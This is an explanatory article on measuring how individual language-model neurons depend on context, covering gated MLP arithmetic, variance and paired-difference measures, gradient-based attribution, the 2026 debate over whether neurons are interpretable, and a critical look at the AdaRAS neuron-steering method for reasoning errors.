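# Measuring context-dependent neuron behaviour to locate errors in language model reasoning

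## What is a neuron in a language model, and how does context change what it does?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a problem, and they sometimes make mistakes in it. Since about 2025, several research groups have looked for these mistakes not only in the text but also in the activity of individual neurons inside the model, testing whether it differs between sound and faulty reasoning. They mostly use models whose weights anyone can download, because the measurements require the model's intermediate values.

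How strongly a neuron activates is a poor guide to whether it helps explain a mistake. One neuron can be strongly active in every text and carry no information about the mistake, while another matters only because its activity changes with the preceding text. Understanding how this happens requires knowing where a neuron sits in the model and what input it receives.

### Where a neuron sits

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta). The model then updates these vectors by repeated addition, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It has a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") block.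 Each block computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the sum at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP acts on each token separately (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). An attention head gives every earlier position a weight and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. The MLP receives information about earlier text only if attention has already added it to the current position's vector.

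Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP block. In the older design, each neuron has a set of input weights, a nonlinear function and a set of output weights. Most current open models use a gated version, which goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). This version gives each neuron a second set of input weights and multiplies the two results together. Shazeer found that this improved the model's predictions on held-out text, but had no explanation for the gain. The variant called SwiGLU is now standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

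For one neuron at one token, with x for the residual stream vector after a rescaling step, the computation runs:

- gate value: g = w_gate · x
- input value: u = w_in · x
- activation: a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))
- contribution to the residual stream: a × w_out

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The activation a is a single number, computed just before the output weights are applied. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of components that could reproduce its handling of subject-verb agreement. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the components were these activations than when they were coordinates of the block's output.

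Swish is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28. A strong activation therefore needs an open gate (g well above zero), and u then determines its sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) conclude in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, depending on context. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. A negative activation therefore has a different effect from no activation. A neuron that swings between +4 and −4 has an average of zero even though it is strongly active.

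### The same token in different texts

We can show the effect of context with a made-up neuron in a two-number residual stream, leaving out the rescaling. Suppose the current token is "=", with the vector (2, 0), and the neuron has gate weights (1, 0) and input weights (0.5, 1). Attention adds a different vector to this one depending on which tokens came before the "=".

| Text before "=" | Attention adds | x | g | Swish(g) | u | Activation |
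|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | (0, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 1.76 | 2.5 | 4.40 |
| 7 − 5 | (0, −1.5) | (2, −1.5) | 2 | 1.76 | −0.5 | −0.88 |
| total (a line of code) | (−4, 3) | (−2, 3) | −2 | −0.24 | 2 | −0.48 |

The token and the weights are the same in every row, so all of the variation comes from context. Context dependence is the part of a neuron's variation that remains when the current token stays fixed. The activation is negative in the subtraction because u has changed sign, and in the line of code because the gate has nearly shut. The second is a much weaker event, although the two values are similar.

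The addition and the subtraction also have the same gate value, which matters when comparing studies that record different quantities. The score in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is Swish(g) multiplied by the neuron's direct effect on the token the model is writing. It leaves out u, so for a given next token it would be the same in the first two rows. *NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a neuron over time using the absolute value of its activation, which discards the sign.

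Real neurons behave this way too. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies GPT-2 Small, an old and small model with ungated MLPs. It fixes the current token as "the" and examines six first-layer attention heads that spread their weight over a long stretch of text. Their combined effect on a neuron is roughly a sum with one term for each earlier token. For one neuron, words such as "colour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise the sum, and "color", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. The neuron therefore distinguishes Commonwealth from American English at the word "the", which is identical in both varieties. Across a thousand web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contributions, though only for first-layer neurons of this type.

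Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the seventh layer of Pythia 1B, another small open model, that responds to the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages have the same keyword. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) measured neurons at a fixed token while removing more and more of the text before it, and found that neurons in later layers needed, on average, much more of that text to activate.

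Dialect and programming language are easy cases because they stay the same for whole pages. Correctness can vary from one reasoning step to the next, and a model may not have a neuron that tracks it. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

### Which runs to compare

A reasoning trace is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a wrong number on line two is part of the input for line three. Researchers vary this context in three ways.

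Researchers can compare prompts. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered wrong every time with its official chat formatting around the question, and right every time in a plain question format. The advantage of comparing prompts this way is that the researcher knows exactly what changed between the two runs, but such pairs tend to be short and artificial.

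Researchers can compare repeated attempts at one question. A model usually picks its next token with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different traces. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each question. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, sampled until they could match correct traces with incorrect ones for the same input. Two runs that are alike except in one respect are called a contrastive pair. These matched traces fit that definition only loosely, because after a few words they contain different tokens. A difference in a neuron's average activation may therefore reflect the vocabulary as much as the mistake.

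Researchers can also compare different moments within a single trace. Dong, Jiang and colleagues treat a neuron's activation as a signal over time and examine a sliding window of the last two, four or eight steps, with blank lines marking the boundaries between steps. This method needs no second run, so it can be used while the model is still generating text, but it has no built-in reference for what the neuron would have done if the reasoning had been sound.

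### Two meanings of locating an error

A model is asked how many pencils a school has left if it buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 38. The model writes the following.

1. The total is 17 × 24.
2. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58.
3. 340 + 58 = 398.
4. 398 − 38 = 360, so 360 pencils are left.

The right answer is 370. In one sense, locating the error means finding step 2, where 17 × 4 should be 68. The totals in steps 3 and 4 are also wrong, but only because they carry forward the mistake from step 2. A reader can locate the error in this sense by checking the multiplication, without examining the model's internals.

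In the other sense, locating the error means finding the components that made the model write 58. Some set of attention heads and neurons caused the model's internal state just before that token to favour 58 over 68. They may have acted at that position or several tokens earlier, for instance at the "17". Reading the trace doesn't reveal which components were responsible.

A neuron can predict an error without causing it. For example, a neuron might become active at step 3 whenever a number in the text conflicts with an earlier one. It would predict a wrong final answer well and point roughly to the bad step, but it would not have caused the error, because 58 had already been written. Some failures also have no single wrong step. The failure types described by Dong, Jiang and colleagues include traces that cycle between similar attempts without making progress.

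### Prediction, and the tools for testing causes

The weakest claim about a neuron is that its activity predicts whether the model's answer will be wrong. Researchers usually test this by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to activations from many traces with known outcomes. Gurnee and colleagues, who used probes heavily, warn that probing gives little insight into causation.

The usual measure for such a predictor is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three wrong traces scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct traces scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong trace scores higher in five of the six pairings of a wrong trace with a correct one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the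 AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, it is useful for comparing datasets, but it does not measure how many alarms will be false.

Dong, Yan and colleagues report values from 0.67 to 0.76 for probes on last-token activations in two small Qwen3 models solving competition mathematics problems. They also built a predictor from activations on the prompt alone, before the model had written any steps, and it reached 0.83 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Such a score probably reflects how hard the question is for the model, and it cannot show where in the trace an error will occur.

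Showing that a component affects a model's output requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the component's activation and observes the result. One such intervention, ablation, sets the activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Using zero is simpler but may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which is one reason to prefer the average. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French-language neuron to zero, the prediction loss on French text rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The smaller effect could mean that the neuron matters little or that other neurons do the same job.

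Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama 3 models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. Where a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activations of a selected group of neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The result links the failures to the activations of those neurons, but it is unclear how much of the repair comes from copying an answer the model had already computed, because the patch applies to the later layers, where the answer is already readable from the model's internal state.

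Patching every neuron in turn is slow, so Naganna and colleagues patched only the 2,000 in each layer with the highest attribution scores, which are quick estimates of how much each neuron contributes to a particular output.

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, normally by adding a fixed vector at every token. Arora and colleagues use the word slightly differently, to mean multiplying chosen activations by a constant. On questions such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases by rescaling one neuron in layer 23. Being able to change an answer through one neuron doesn't prove that an error began there, because rescaling the neuron may correct a mistake that began somewhere else.

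## How is a neuron's dependence on context measured?

The simplest summary of a neuron is its mean activation over many tokens, but neurons with the same mean can behave very differently. The table shows the activations of three made-up neurons at two tokens, with each token in two contexts.

| Neuron | Token 1, context A | Token 1, context B | Token 2, context A | Token 2, context B | Mean | Variance |
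|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three neurons have a mean activation of 2 and a variance of 1 (the average squared distance from the mean). P's activation depends only on the token and Q's only on the context, so if context A contained a mistake and context B did not, Q might help to detect it but P could not. R would be harder to use, because context A raises its activation at the first token and lowers it at the second.

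### Differences between contexts

Subtraction removes whatever a neuron does in both contexts. For one token in two contexts, the paired difference is

δ = a(token, context A) − a(token, context B)

For P, δ is 0 at both tokens, and for Q it is 2 at both. Researchers usually average δ over many pairs, which works for P and Q but hides R's dependence on context. R's δ is +2 at one token and −2 at the other, so its average is 0, the same as P's.

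A single odd pair can also produce most of a mean difference. Suppose that over four pairs a steady neuron changes by +1.2, +0.8, +1.1 and +0.9, while an erratic one changes by +7, −1, −1 and −1. Both have a mean difference of 1. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation of the differences separates them, giving 6.3 for the steady neuron and 0.29 for the erratic one. Another check is sign consistency, the share of pairs with the more common sign. This is 100% for the steady neuron and 75% for the erratic one, whose more common sign is negative even though its mean difference is positive.

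Consistency of sign ignores the size of the differences, so one extreme value can't dominate it, but with few pairs a neuron can easily be consistent by chance. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, four pairs would all agree one time in eight. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 neurons, so about 30,000 of them would be perfectly consistent by chance. With twenty pairs, the expected number falls below one. Filters that keep only neurons whose sign flips between correct and incorrect reasoning need many pairs for the same reason.

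The measured difference also depends on whether one subtracts the activations or their absolute values. When an activation changes from +4 to −4, the activations differ by 8 but their absolute values differ by 0.

### Splitting the variance between token and context

The variance of a neuron's activation doesn't require matched pairs, only tokens that occur in several contexts. It splits exactly into two parts:

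Var(a) = Var_t( E[a | t] ) + E_t[ Var(a | t) ]

E[a | t] is the neuron's average activation at token t over all contexts. The first part is the variance of these averages across tokens. Var(a | t) is the variance of the activation at token t across contexts, and the second part is its average over tokens, weighted by how often each token occurs. Dividing the second part by the total variance gives the share of the variance that comes from context.

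P averages 3 at one token and 1 at the other. These averages have a variance of 1, and P's values don't vary within either token, so its context share is 0. Q averages 2 at both tokens, so its variance between tokens is 0. Its values within each token are 3 and 1, which have a variance of 1, so its context share is 1. R's context share is also 1, so the variance detects a neuron that the average difference would have missed.

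The variance doesn't show whether context A raised or lowered the activation. It also doesn't distinguish a response to a mistake from a response to dialect, subject matter or position in the text, so a neuron with a high context share may not be responding to mistakes.

The split is also inaccurate when tokens are rare. Suppose we sample two contexts at random for each token, where each context is equally likely to be like A or like B. For about half the tokens, both contexts will be of the same kind, and Q's average will be 3 or 1 instead of 2. Across many tokens, half of Q's variance would then appear to come from the token. Tokens that occur only once, as many numbers in a calculation do, add nothing to the context part.

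### When a shared word looks like a shared concept

Mixing up token and context also affects how researchers count polysemantic neurons. If a neuron is active at "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers, it counts as responding to two unrelated concepts under a standard score, but it may only be responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how often this happens in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*. They took 407 nouns and verbs with more than one sense from texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and ran sentences containing them through nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the neurons' activations at the chosen word for four kinds of sentence pair.

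| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

With M for the average similarity of the activations in each kind of pair, their ratio is:

R_lex = [M(same word, different meaning) − M(different word, same meaning)] / [M(same word, same meaning) − M(different word, different meaning)]

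A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. The ratio was positive in every layer of every model. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, as expected if attention gradually adds the context that determines the word's meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word used in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms, and the ratio was 0.45.

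To measure context dependence strictly, Ait Hou and Hwa kept the word fixed and divided the difference between an individual neuron's mean activations in the word's two senses by the standard deviation. Fewer than 1% of neurons scored above 2, the threshold for calling a neuron sense-selective. Without using the sense labels, they also looked for word detectors, neurons that respond reliably to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67% of these detectors barely distinguished the senses (a score below 0.5), and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

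An ablation experiment tested whether sense-selective neurons matter to the model by measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. Replacing the activations of 142 neurons selective for one sense of a word with their averages raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons selective for the other sense, the corresponding changes were +0.55 and −0.10. Ablating 142 random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 and 0.32 on the two sets of sentences, so the 0.55 increase could be noise. The 2.62 increase is much better evidence that sense-selective neurons matter.

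The correction lowers the polysemanticity score of each word detector and leaves the other neurons alone:

adjusted score = raw score − R_lex × average raw score in that layer

In GPT-2 this reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average over all layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call these figures a lower bound, because they adjusted only the fifty strongest detectors for each word. Still, most of the flagged neurons stayed flagged. The method also requires sense labels, so it doesn't yet work on ordinary text. When comparing contexts, it is better to compare activations at the same word where possible, since a shared word affects activations more than a shared meaning does.

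### Finding context-sensitive neurons from the weights

The measures so far all require running the model on many texts. Gibson, who found the neuron in GPT-2 Small that separates Commonwealth from American English, needed only the model's weights and a single text. This is difficult because the weight an attention head gives an earlier token depends on the rest of the text. Each of these weights is a fraction. The numerator depends on the token and how far back it is, and the denominator is the sum of the numerators for the whole text.

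The six heads in that study attend widely and respond only weakly to which tokens are present, so their denominators stay roughly constant from one text to the next. Gibson measures them once, on a "calibration text", and treats them as fixed. With "the" as the current token, halfway through the longest text the model can take in, the heads' combined effect on neuron j becomes a simple sum:

effect on neuron j ≈ Σᵢ posᵢ × cⱼ(xᵢ)

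The sum runs over the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on. The weight posᵢ depends only on distance, and cⱼ gives every token in the vocabulary a positive or negative number that comes from the model's weights.

To find neurons that respond to context, Gibson ranks them by the twentieth-largest absolute value of cⱼ, which excludes neurons that only a handful of words affect strongly. The tokens at the two ends of a neuron's list suggest what it responds to. Besides the dialect neuron, the method found neurons for astronomy, religious texts and computer code. The dialect neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for subjects absent from that text.

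The approximation is less reliable for some kinds of text. It underestimated the effect on the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of very common words, and computer code also shifts some of the denominators. Two larger obstacles limit its use on reasoning errors. First, Llama and Qwen models encode position by rotating vectors, which Gibson considers much harder to analyse in this way. Second, a sum of this kind barely depends on word order. It would be almost the same after "3 + 4 = 7" as after "7 + 4 = 3", so it can pick out neurons that respond to a topic or a dialect, but is unlikely to pick out ones that respond to a wrong calculation.

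### Different concepts at different strengths

Measures based on differences or variances treat larger changes in activation as more meaningful. This may be wrong for polysemantic neurons. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, grouped individual neurons' activations by the concept in the text and found that the activations for each concept tended to fall in their own range, often in a bell curve, with little overlap between concepts.

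Suppose a neuron's activations are around 2 in texts about sport and around 5 in texts about law. Its mean of 3.5 is typical of neither. A rise from 1.5 to 2.5 stays within the sport range, while a rise from 3.2 to 4.2 could move the neuron from one range to the other. The interpretation of δ therefore depends on the neuron's starting activation, and a histogram for each context is more informative than an average.

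Haider and colleagues changed a neuron only when its activation fell in the range for the concept they wanted to affect. This still controlled the concept effectively, and it damaged other concepts and the model's general performance much less than masking the whole neuron did. The result counts against ablation as a test of what a polysemantic neuron does, because setting the neuron's activation to zero removes its contribution to every concept at once.

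### Difference multiplied by gradient

Context can change a neuron's activation a great deal without affecting the model's answer. Activation patching would show whether the change affects the answer, but it takes one run per neuron, or 239,616 runs for a single pair of prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying each neuron's difference in activation between the two prompts by a gradient estimates the effect for all neurons in two forward passes and one backward pass.

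The first step is to choose a number m that summarises the output. This is usually the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens, where a logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. The gradient ∂m/∂aᵢ is the rate at which m changes when the activation of neuron i changes slightly. If we copied the neuron's activation from a source prompt into a destination prompt, the effect would be roughly:

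change in m ≈ [aᵢ(source) − aᵢ(destination)] × ∂m/∂aᵢ

The gradient comes from the destination prompt. A neuron with a gradient of 5 and no difference in activation between the prompts scores 0, however much influence it has in general. A neuron with a difference of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.04, and one with a difference of 1.5 and a gradient of 0.8 scores 1.2. The estimate is linear, so it is accurate for small changes and less accurate where the model's response curves.

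The post *do we need sparsity afterall*, on the forum LessWrong, tests this estimate on Gemma 2 2B. The destination prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with Austin. The source prompt replaced Dallas with San Francisco, so its answer is Sacramento. The experiment copied the activations of the highest-scoring neurons in layer 19 from the source prompt to the destination prompt at several token positions. This raised the probability of Sacramento on the Dallas prompt from 0.07% to 15.4%, but its logit was still 0.43 below Austin's, compared with 6.15 below before the change.

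The estimate predicted an improvement of 7.70, and the actual improvement was 5.71. Neuron 270 in the layer accounted for 70 to 80% of the prediction. The post's summary attributes the whole effect to this neuron, but the detailed account describes a patch of several neurons, so the neuron's share of the measured effect is uncertain. In 12 further runs with neurons from several layers, the patch made the model prefer Sacramento in 9, sometimes with as few as five neurons from the later layers. Patching random neurons had almost no effect, and reversing the sign of the differences reversed the effect in all 12 runs.

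One commenter objected that this was unsurprising, because sorting by gradient would find a small group of neurons with large effects even in a network of random neurons. The author replied that the ranking uses the product, not the gradient alone, and that many neurons with large gradients hardly differ between the prompts and don't transfer the fact. The author also reported that the highest peaks of the top-ranked neurons were about twice as far from their usual activity as those of the average neuron, which made the top-ranked neurons easier to interpret.

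The reply explains what the difference adds but doesn't fully answer the objection. A search for the largest predicted effects among 240,000 neurons will find large effects, and comparing them with random neurons only confirms that the search worked. The evidence would be more convincing if a neuron chosen on one pair of cities also transferred the answer for pairs not used to choose it. In one control, differences taken from the wrong source prompt weakened the effect only moderately, so part of what the patch carried over was probably general to questions about state capitals. The project was a 20-hour exploratory exercise and is best read as a clear demonstration of the method.

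### Few neurons, or a few combinations of them?

All of these measures depend on the assumption that a single neuron is a sensible thing to measure, which most interpretability researchers doubted for years. They usually explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts than neurons and stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. On this view, one should first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

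Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement. Using pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", they ranked components by how much each contributed to the choice between "are" and "is". They then kept the top components and set all the others to their average values. A set of components is faithful if it reproduces the full model's preference on its own, and complete if removing it destroys that preference. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were close to perfect on both measures. Neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features.

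This result depended on the attribution score. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over steps between the two activations. With this score, they needed somewhat larger sets of neurons than of autoencoder features. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as linear functions fixed at the current input, then multiplies the difference between the two activations by the resulting gradient. RelP takes one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients.

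Arora and colleagues also tested a version without a second prompt, which sets the comparison value to zero and so scores each neuron by its activation alone. Small sets of neurons still reproduced the agreement behaviour. But because nothing is subtracted, a neuron that activates equally strongly in every text can again score highly. They used this version for questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, it selected 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, rescaling the group changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Both tasks are short, and 257 neurons for one answer is already too many for a person to read easily.

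The case for neurons became a public dispute in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped propose the superposition account. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most neurons that look polysemantic expanded from one idea during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

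How many neurons pass depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says this in a note to his figure, and adds that weak activations make a large difference. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In 2023 his team at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the blogger thezvi points out that this figure and the later 90% are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Because the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

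Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The best-known example, from an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Allowing descriptions this abstract makes it easier to find one that covers everything a neuron responds to.

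Goodfire's technical companion from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), focused less on what a neuron responds to and more on what it does. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Using short written descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

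They also ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on prediction. The result is harder to apply to reasoning errors, because average loss depends mostly on ordinary text, and a small rise in the average could hide a large one at the few tokens where a calculation goes wrong. A neuron's rare second mode may contribute almost nothing on typical text and still matter in one wrong answer. Telling a neuron's preferred texts from random ones is also a fairly easy test. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) focuses on the choice of texts and recalls that an original purpose of the field was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations.

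Other evidence suggests that a neuron with several meanings need not be ambiguous in any particular text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the name "John" in both texts. This favours measuring neurons in a specific context over giving each one a permanent label.

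Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons tend to have related meanings. This finding is relevant to another of Nanda's objections, reported by Hindustan Times, that explaining some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can have effects in combination that none has alone.

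The measures in this section can miss the effects of such combinations. Suppose an output m is the product of two neurons' activations, and both activations rise from 0 in one prompt to 1 in the other. The output also rises from 0 to 1. In the first prompt, the gradient for each neuron equals the other neuron's activation, which is 0, so difference times gradient scores both neurons at 0. Patching either neuron alone into the first prompt also leaves m at 0, and m changes only when both are patched together. Gated neurons multiply two quantities that depend on earlier neurons, so a model can produce interactions of this kind.

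## Which neurons behave differently in correct and incorrect reasoning?

Researchers apply the paired difference to reasoning by subtracting a neuron's activity in traces that end in a wrong answer from its activity in traces that end in the right one. Dong, Yan and colleagues do this in AdaRAS (Adaptive Reasoning Activation Steering), published in January 2026. They use the difference to choose about fifty neurons and then to shift those neurons' activations while the model works on new problems.

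### How AdaRAS chooses neurons

Dong, Yan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer 60 AIME problems and 104 problems from the easier AMC-12 competition, eight times each. They kept only the 15 AIME and 13 AMC-12 problems with exactly four correct and four incorrect traces. Each problem contributes equally to both groups, so differences between the groups can't be due to the incorrect traces coming from harder problems.

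For the probe study, the researchers ran two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on these traces and recorded their activations. A neuron whose activation differs between correct and incorrect traces is therefore responding to text that another model wrote, and it may not behave the same way when the small model makes its own mistakes.

Each neuron i gets a score:

Sᵢ = mean activation in correct traces − mean activation in incorrect traces

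The means cover whole traces, so they don't show when the two groups diverge. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tracked this in Qwen3-8B, using directions in one layer's activations instead of single neurons. Along two directions related to uncertainty, correct and incorrect traces started at similar levels. The correct traces then stayed less uncertain and shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while the incorrect ones did not. A neuron's large S may therefore partly reflect the model's confidence during the last few paragraphs, which is of little help in locating the error.

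AdaRAS then drops every neuron whose two means have the same sign. This removes a neuron that averages 5 in correct traces and 3 in incorrect ones, a difference of 2, but not one that averages +0.2 and −0.1, a difference of only 0.3. From the remaining neurons, AdaRAS takes the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the neurons in Qwen3-1.7B.

AdaRAS applies the filter because a change of sign reverses a gated neuron's effect on the residual stream. That is true of the activation at a single token, but the filter uses means over thousands of tokens. The neuron with means of +0.2 and −0.1 might swing between +4 and −4 in both kinds of trace, and be positive slightly more often in the correct ones. The neuron that AdaRAS drops contributes 40% less in incorrect traces, and that difference could easily matter more.

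### Steering, and when to do it

While the model generates an answer, AdaRAS adds a fixed amount to each chosen neuron's activation:

new aᵢ = aᵢ + α × Sᵢ

The constant α sets the strength, and Dong, Yan and colleagues searched for the best value between 0.1 and 0.3. With α = 0.3, the neuron with a score of 0.3 gets an extra 0.09 at every token. If nothing else changed, its mean in a failing trace would rise from −0.1 to −0.01, still well short of the +0.2 typical of correct traces.

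Steering can also spoil an answer that would have been right, so Dong, Yan and colleagues steer only when the prompt-based classifier with the AUROC of 0.83 predicts that the model will get the problem wrong. For AIME, they trained the classifier on 662 examples and kept 166 for validation. The classifier adds about a tenth of a second per problem.

The probes with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.76 are separate classifiers, and they had little data. Only 24 AIME traces, a fifth of the total, were set aside for testing. With 12 correct and 12 incorrect traces, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.1, though averaging over five such splits would reduce it to roughly 0.05.

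A larger concern is that the split was random, so traces for the same problem could end up in both the training and test data. All correct traces for a problem reach the same answer. A probe could therefore do better than chance by recognising that answer, without detecting anything about the reasoning. Putting all traces for a problem in the same set would prevent this.

### Three questions out of 23

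AdaRAS had its most striking result on the 2024 AIME, where it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 47.83% to 60.87%. The researchers tested it on only 23 of the 30 problems because they had used the other seven to choose neurons, so the improvement was from 11 correct answers to 14.

Suppose the steered model solved three new problems and lost none. If steering made no real difference, and each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the three changes would be all gains or all losses one time in four. The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, involve equally small numbers. The table converts the published percentages for Qwen3-1.7B into numbers of correct answers.

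| Version | AIME 2024 (of 23) | AIME 2025 (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| Neurons chosen with a probe | 10 | 11 |
| AdaRAS without the sign filter | 12 | 10 |
| AdaRAS without the failure predictor | 13 | 10 |
| Full AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |

The full method has the best score in both columns, but removing the sign filter or the failure predictor lowers the score by only one or two problems per column. The contrast is clearest with steering random neurons, which gave 14 correct answers out of 45, against 26 for the full method. The unsteered model got 20, so part of that gap comes from random steering making the model worse.

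Small changes to the prompt had effects of a similar size. Without the phrase "Let's think step by step", the unsteered model solved 7 of the 2024 problems instead of 11, and 11 of the 2025 problems instead of 9.

Larger test sets show smaller gains. On 150 other AIME problems, the number of correct answers rose from 71 to 79. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it rose from 115 to 118 of 149, and with stricter checks of the same programs from 104 to 109. All three scores rose, but even the gain of eight AIME problems is weak evidence unless steering caused the model to fail very few problems it had solved without steering. If steering gained 20 problems and lost 12, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

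The larger sets also give a better comparison between choosing neurons by mean difference, as AdaRAS does, and choosing them with a probe. On MATH-500 (competition mathematics), AdaRAS solved 432 of the 500 problems and the probe-based version solved 427. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they solved 1,175 and 1,165 of 1,319. The probe-based version did better on the AMC-12, solving 67 of 91 problems compared with 64 for AdaRAS. The selection rule therefore seems to change accuracy by about one percentage point, with the mean difference ahead on most sets.

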